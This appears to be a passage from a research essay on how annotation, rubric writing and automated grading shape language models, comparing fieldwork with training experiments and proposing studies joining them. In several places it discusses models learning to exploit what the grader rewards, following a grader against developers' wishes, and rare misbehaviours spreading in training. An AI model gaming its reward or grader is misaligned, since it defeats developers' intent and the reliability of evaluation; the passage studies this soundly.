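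Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds on one kind of task. A trick that suits that task can earn a reward in every round. If the 1,000 rounds are instead split evenly among 50 kinds of task, a trick that suits one kind can earn a reward in only 20 rounds, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all 1,000. Developers often add variety to stop models from learning narrow tricks, but that variety can favor models that work out what the grader rewards.

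*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait correlates with success. In its simplest simulation, rewards depended on the quality of an action, and the trait was only correlated with quality, positively or negatively. Traits spread when they correlated positively with reward and declined when they correlated negatively.

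*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea to forecasting. Its developers measured how common each behavior was before reinforcement learning and how much higher or lower it scored than the alternatives. After fitting one constant to a single run, they could predict whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Predicted and actual reward gains had a correlation of 0.79 across 318 runs.

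Early measurement matters because a rare habit can become common during training. In a simplified calculation, if a habit appears in 1% of a model's answers and each round of training raises its odds by 5%, it will appear in about 10% of answers after 50 rounds and 57% after 100. When the habit is still at 1%, an annotator who sees it has no reason to mention it in an interview, and an engineer may not see it at all.

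These experiments have the opposite limitation from fieldwork. Højmark and colleagues created the conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership for their experiments, so their results show what a model may do when the two disagree, but not how often a real grader departs from what a company wants or which decision caused it to.

| Question | Tests and training experiments | Fieldwork |
| --- | --- | --- |
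| Does a measure capture the concept it is named after? | Can test this if there is a second measure | Can raise doubts, but can't measure the gap |
| Why did a team choose it, and what did it reject? | Can't tell | Can often find out |
| Does a model follow its grader or its developers? | Can test this with access to the model | Can't tell |
| Will a rare habit spread in training? | Early forecasts look promising | Can't tell |
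| Did a certain rule or deadline change a model? | Can test this by training with and without it | Can identify the rule or deadline to test |

### Small samples and restricted access

Most fieldwork involves few people. In the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, the interview studies averaged 27 participants. That is enough to discover that a habit exists, but too few to measure how common it is. If one practitioner in ten has a habit, a random group of 27 has about a 94% chance of including at least one of them. If nine of the 27 have it, the true share could plausibly be anything from a fifth to a half, and that assumes random selection, which interview studies hardly ever use.

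Surveys reach more people, and the 28 papers that used them averaged 201 respondents. But a survey only covers what researchers already knew to ask about. Another 26 papers used workshops, with about 12 people each. Only two used controlled experiments, and hardly any were based on watching people work, so the reviewed research is mostly what practitioners told researchers about their jobs.

It also provides little evidence about the places where much of the labeling happens. Only nine of the 161 papers reviewed included participants from Asia. The review gives inconsistent figures for the share of American participants, but the United States ranks first in all of them. Studies of annotators in India or Madagascar partly make up for this.

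Findings can also go out of date. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in early studies had often done no fairness testing, while many in studies published after 2023 had an established procedure for it. Some teams now consider fairness while still formulating the problem, which Deng and colleagues contrast with what Passi and Barocas saw. A company like CarCorp might behave differently today. However, the evidence of improvement also comes largely from interviews, and people who know that fairness matters to their employer may be more likely to say they test for it.

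Companies decide which researchers to let in and may set conditions for those they admit, as the annotation firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia did through non-disclosure agreements. A firm that treats its annotators badly has good reason to refuse, which would make published cases look better than average. But researchers also prefer to write about striking failures, which would make published cases look worse, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

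Access is hardest to get where the most capable models are built. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents for six series of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, for answers to ten questions. Some answers were in the appendices of documents 100 pages long. The developers all aimed for some version of helpful, harmless and truthful models, and most described the form of the human ratings and how they used them in training. They disclosed much less about who chose these aims, what should happen when they conflict, how they picked and trained annotators, and how they selected prompts.

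These gaps closely match what a fieldworker would ask about. Chalkidis's survey ends in 2025, so newer documents may contain more. A company may also have discussed a conflict between its aims at length without publishing the discussion. Ethnographers have rarely had access to company meetings, though outsiders have occasionally had similar access to models, as Apollo's researchers did when they worked with OpenAI on versions of o3.

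### Theories that decide what to look for

A fieldworker's theory can shape the findings before the first visit. Miceli and Posada take the idea of a dispositif from Michel Foucault, who wrote about how institutions exercise power, and interpret annotators' obedience as an effect of power. Harvey and colleagues start from measurement theory and find problems of reliability and validity. If both teams watched an annotator ask a client about a bench and a ledge, Miceli and Posada would record submission, while Harvey and colleagues would record an ambiguous instruction.

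Both accounts may be right, and it is hard to observe anything without some idea of what matters. But if researchers treat annotators' objections as evidence of the client's power, and a lack of objections as evidence that annotators have accepted it, no observation could count against the theory. It would help if researchers wrote down in advance what a workplace without the effect would look like. For instance, "obedience" would be a poor description of a company where clients often changed a rule after an annotator complained.

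Quantitative researchers make such choices too. When Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by topic, they put a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" with a "content safety dataset". Another team might have separated them, which would have changed the correlations. But Desai and colleagues published the scores, so anyone who disagrees with the groups can try others, whereas fieldworkers can rarely publish their notes without exposing the people in them.

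### The missing link to the model

For alignment, the most serious limit of fieldwork is that it almost never traces a practice through to a model's behavior, and bad practices often don't produce bad models. A researcher may see that hurried annotators stop reading the guidelines, but usually doesn't know how many labels this changed, whether reviewers corrected them, or whether the errors were random enough for training to average them out.

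Some researchers have closed part of this gap, as Kern and colleagues did with their screen layouts and Movva and colleagues did by reversing votes. Neither group observed a workplace or trained a modern chatbot. Evidence about what people did at work and evidence about what a large model then did still mostly come from different projects.

### When models do the grading

Much of this fieldwork is about people who draw boxes around cars or sort comments. Many developers now leave much of the grading to models and programs, so a critic could reasonably say that studies of annotators' pay and deadlines describe a job that is going away.

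The critic is right about some details, since a grading program doesn't skip difficult items to protect its accuracy rate and isn't paid per picture. But human ratings are still in use. In September 2026, 404 Media was still reporting on OpenAI projects with more than ten thousand contractors. The usual reply is stronger, that people still write the specifications, rubrics and tests the automated grader applies, even where no person rates an answer.

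Good evidence shows that automated graders can be wrong. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) calls the training reward an imperfect measure of the task and cites work by Xu and colleagues on checkers that reject correct math answers. A checker might reject 0.5, for example, if its author expected 1/2.

Rubrics can also fail because a language model applying them may give different verdicts on the same answer. *RAR²* (2026) tested for this by having a model judge the same answers several times. In training on HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the learning signal. Verdicts were steadier when the judge always picked its most likely output. But this setting reduced agreement with experts by more than 15% compared with a higher-effort setting, so checking only for consistency would have favored the worse judge.

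But this evidence doesn't fully support the reply, because it doesn't show that the rubric writers caused the problem. A verdict may change because a criterion such as "explains the risk clearly" is vague, or because the judge isn't good enough to apply a clear one. Researchers could test this by having physicians rewrite the unstable criteria while keeping the judge the same. If the verdicts became both steadier and closer to the experts', the wording was at least part of the cause.

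Few studies have directly observed people writing rubrics and tests. The best example so far is probably the study of nine practitioners whose criteria kept changing while they graded, and that was only a short exercise. People may also write less of this material in future. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

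Still, automation can make the remaining human decisions matter more. If a rubric author overlooks something, the mistake affects every score, and there is no colleague whose different label would reveal it. So the reply seems right for now, though it depends more on this reasoning than on fieldwork. Researchers can use the older labeling studies to decide what to ask rubric writers, but they shouldn't assume the answers will be the same.

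### Studies that would join the two

A researcher could sit in on the meetings where a team designs a reward, and record the versions it rejects as well as the one it picks. Suppose a team argues about whether a rubric should give points for citing a source. Engineers would take 1,000 answers from the model before training and score them under both versions. If answers with needless citations score above average under one version and below average under the other, the kind of formula used for Beam predicts that training will make needless citations more common with the first version and less common with the second. The engineers would then train a small model with each version to check the prediction. Most of the effort would go into observing the meetings, since scoring 1,000 answers twice takes little work.

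Researchers could also work backward from suspicious benchmarks. They would pick ten benchmarks that disagree with others measuring the same concept and ten that agree, then interview the people who designed them and the companies that report scores on them. The interviewers shouldn't know which group a benchmark belongs to, or they may look for mistakes only where they expect them. If designers in both groups describe the same shortcuts, those shortcuts probably don't explain the disagreement.

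An experimenter could study rubric writing by randomly dividing 40 physicians into two groups. One group would learn what the chatbot is for and who will use it, while the other would get only a template. Both would write rubrics for the same conversations, and the same judge would use them to score the same answers. The person whose purpose the chatbot is meant to serve would rank those answers without seeing any rubric. If knowing the purpose helps, scores from the first group's rubrics should match that ranking better. An observer who listened to both groups might also learn what the second group had to guess.

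Such projects need access to both the people and the models. Apollo Research has announced a pilot of embedded evaluations with OpenAI, and a similar arrangement could perhaps include someone who studies meetings. The company and the researchers should agree in advance to publish the results whatever they are, removing details where necessary.

Fieldworkers could test the value of their work in the same way. After a month with a team of raters, an observer would list ten habits that the model is likely to pick up, and seal the list before training begins. A colleague who had read only the guidelines would do the same. Engineers would then measure all 20 habits before and after training. If the observer's list was no more accurate than the colleague's, the observer might still have learned a good deal about the raters' work, but little that helped predict the model's behavior.
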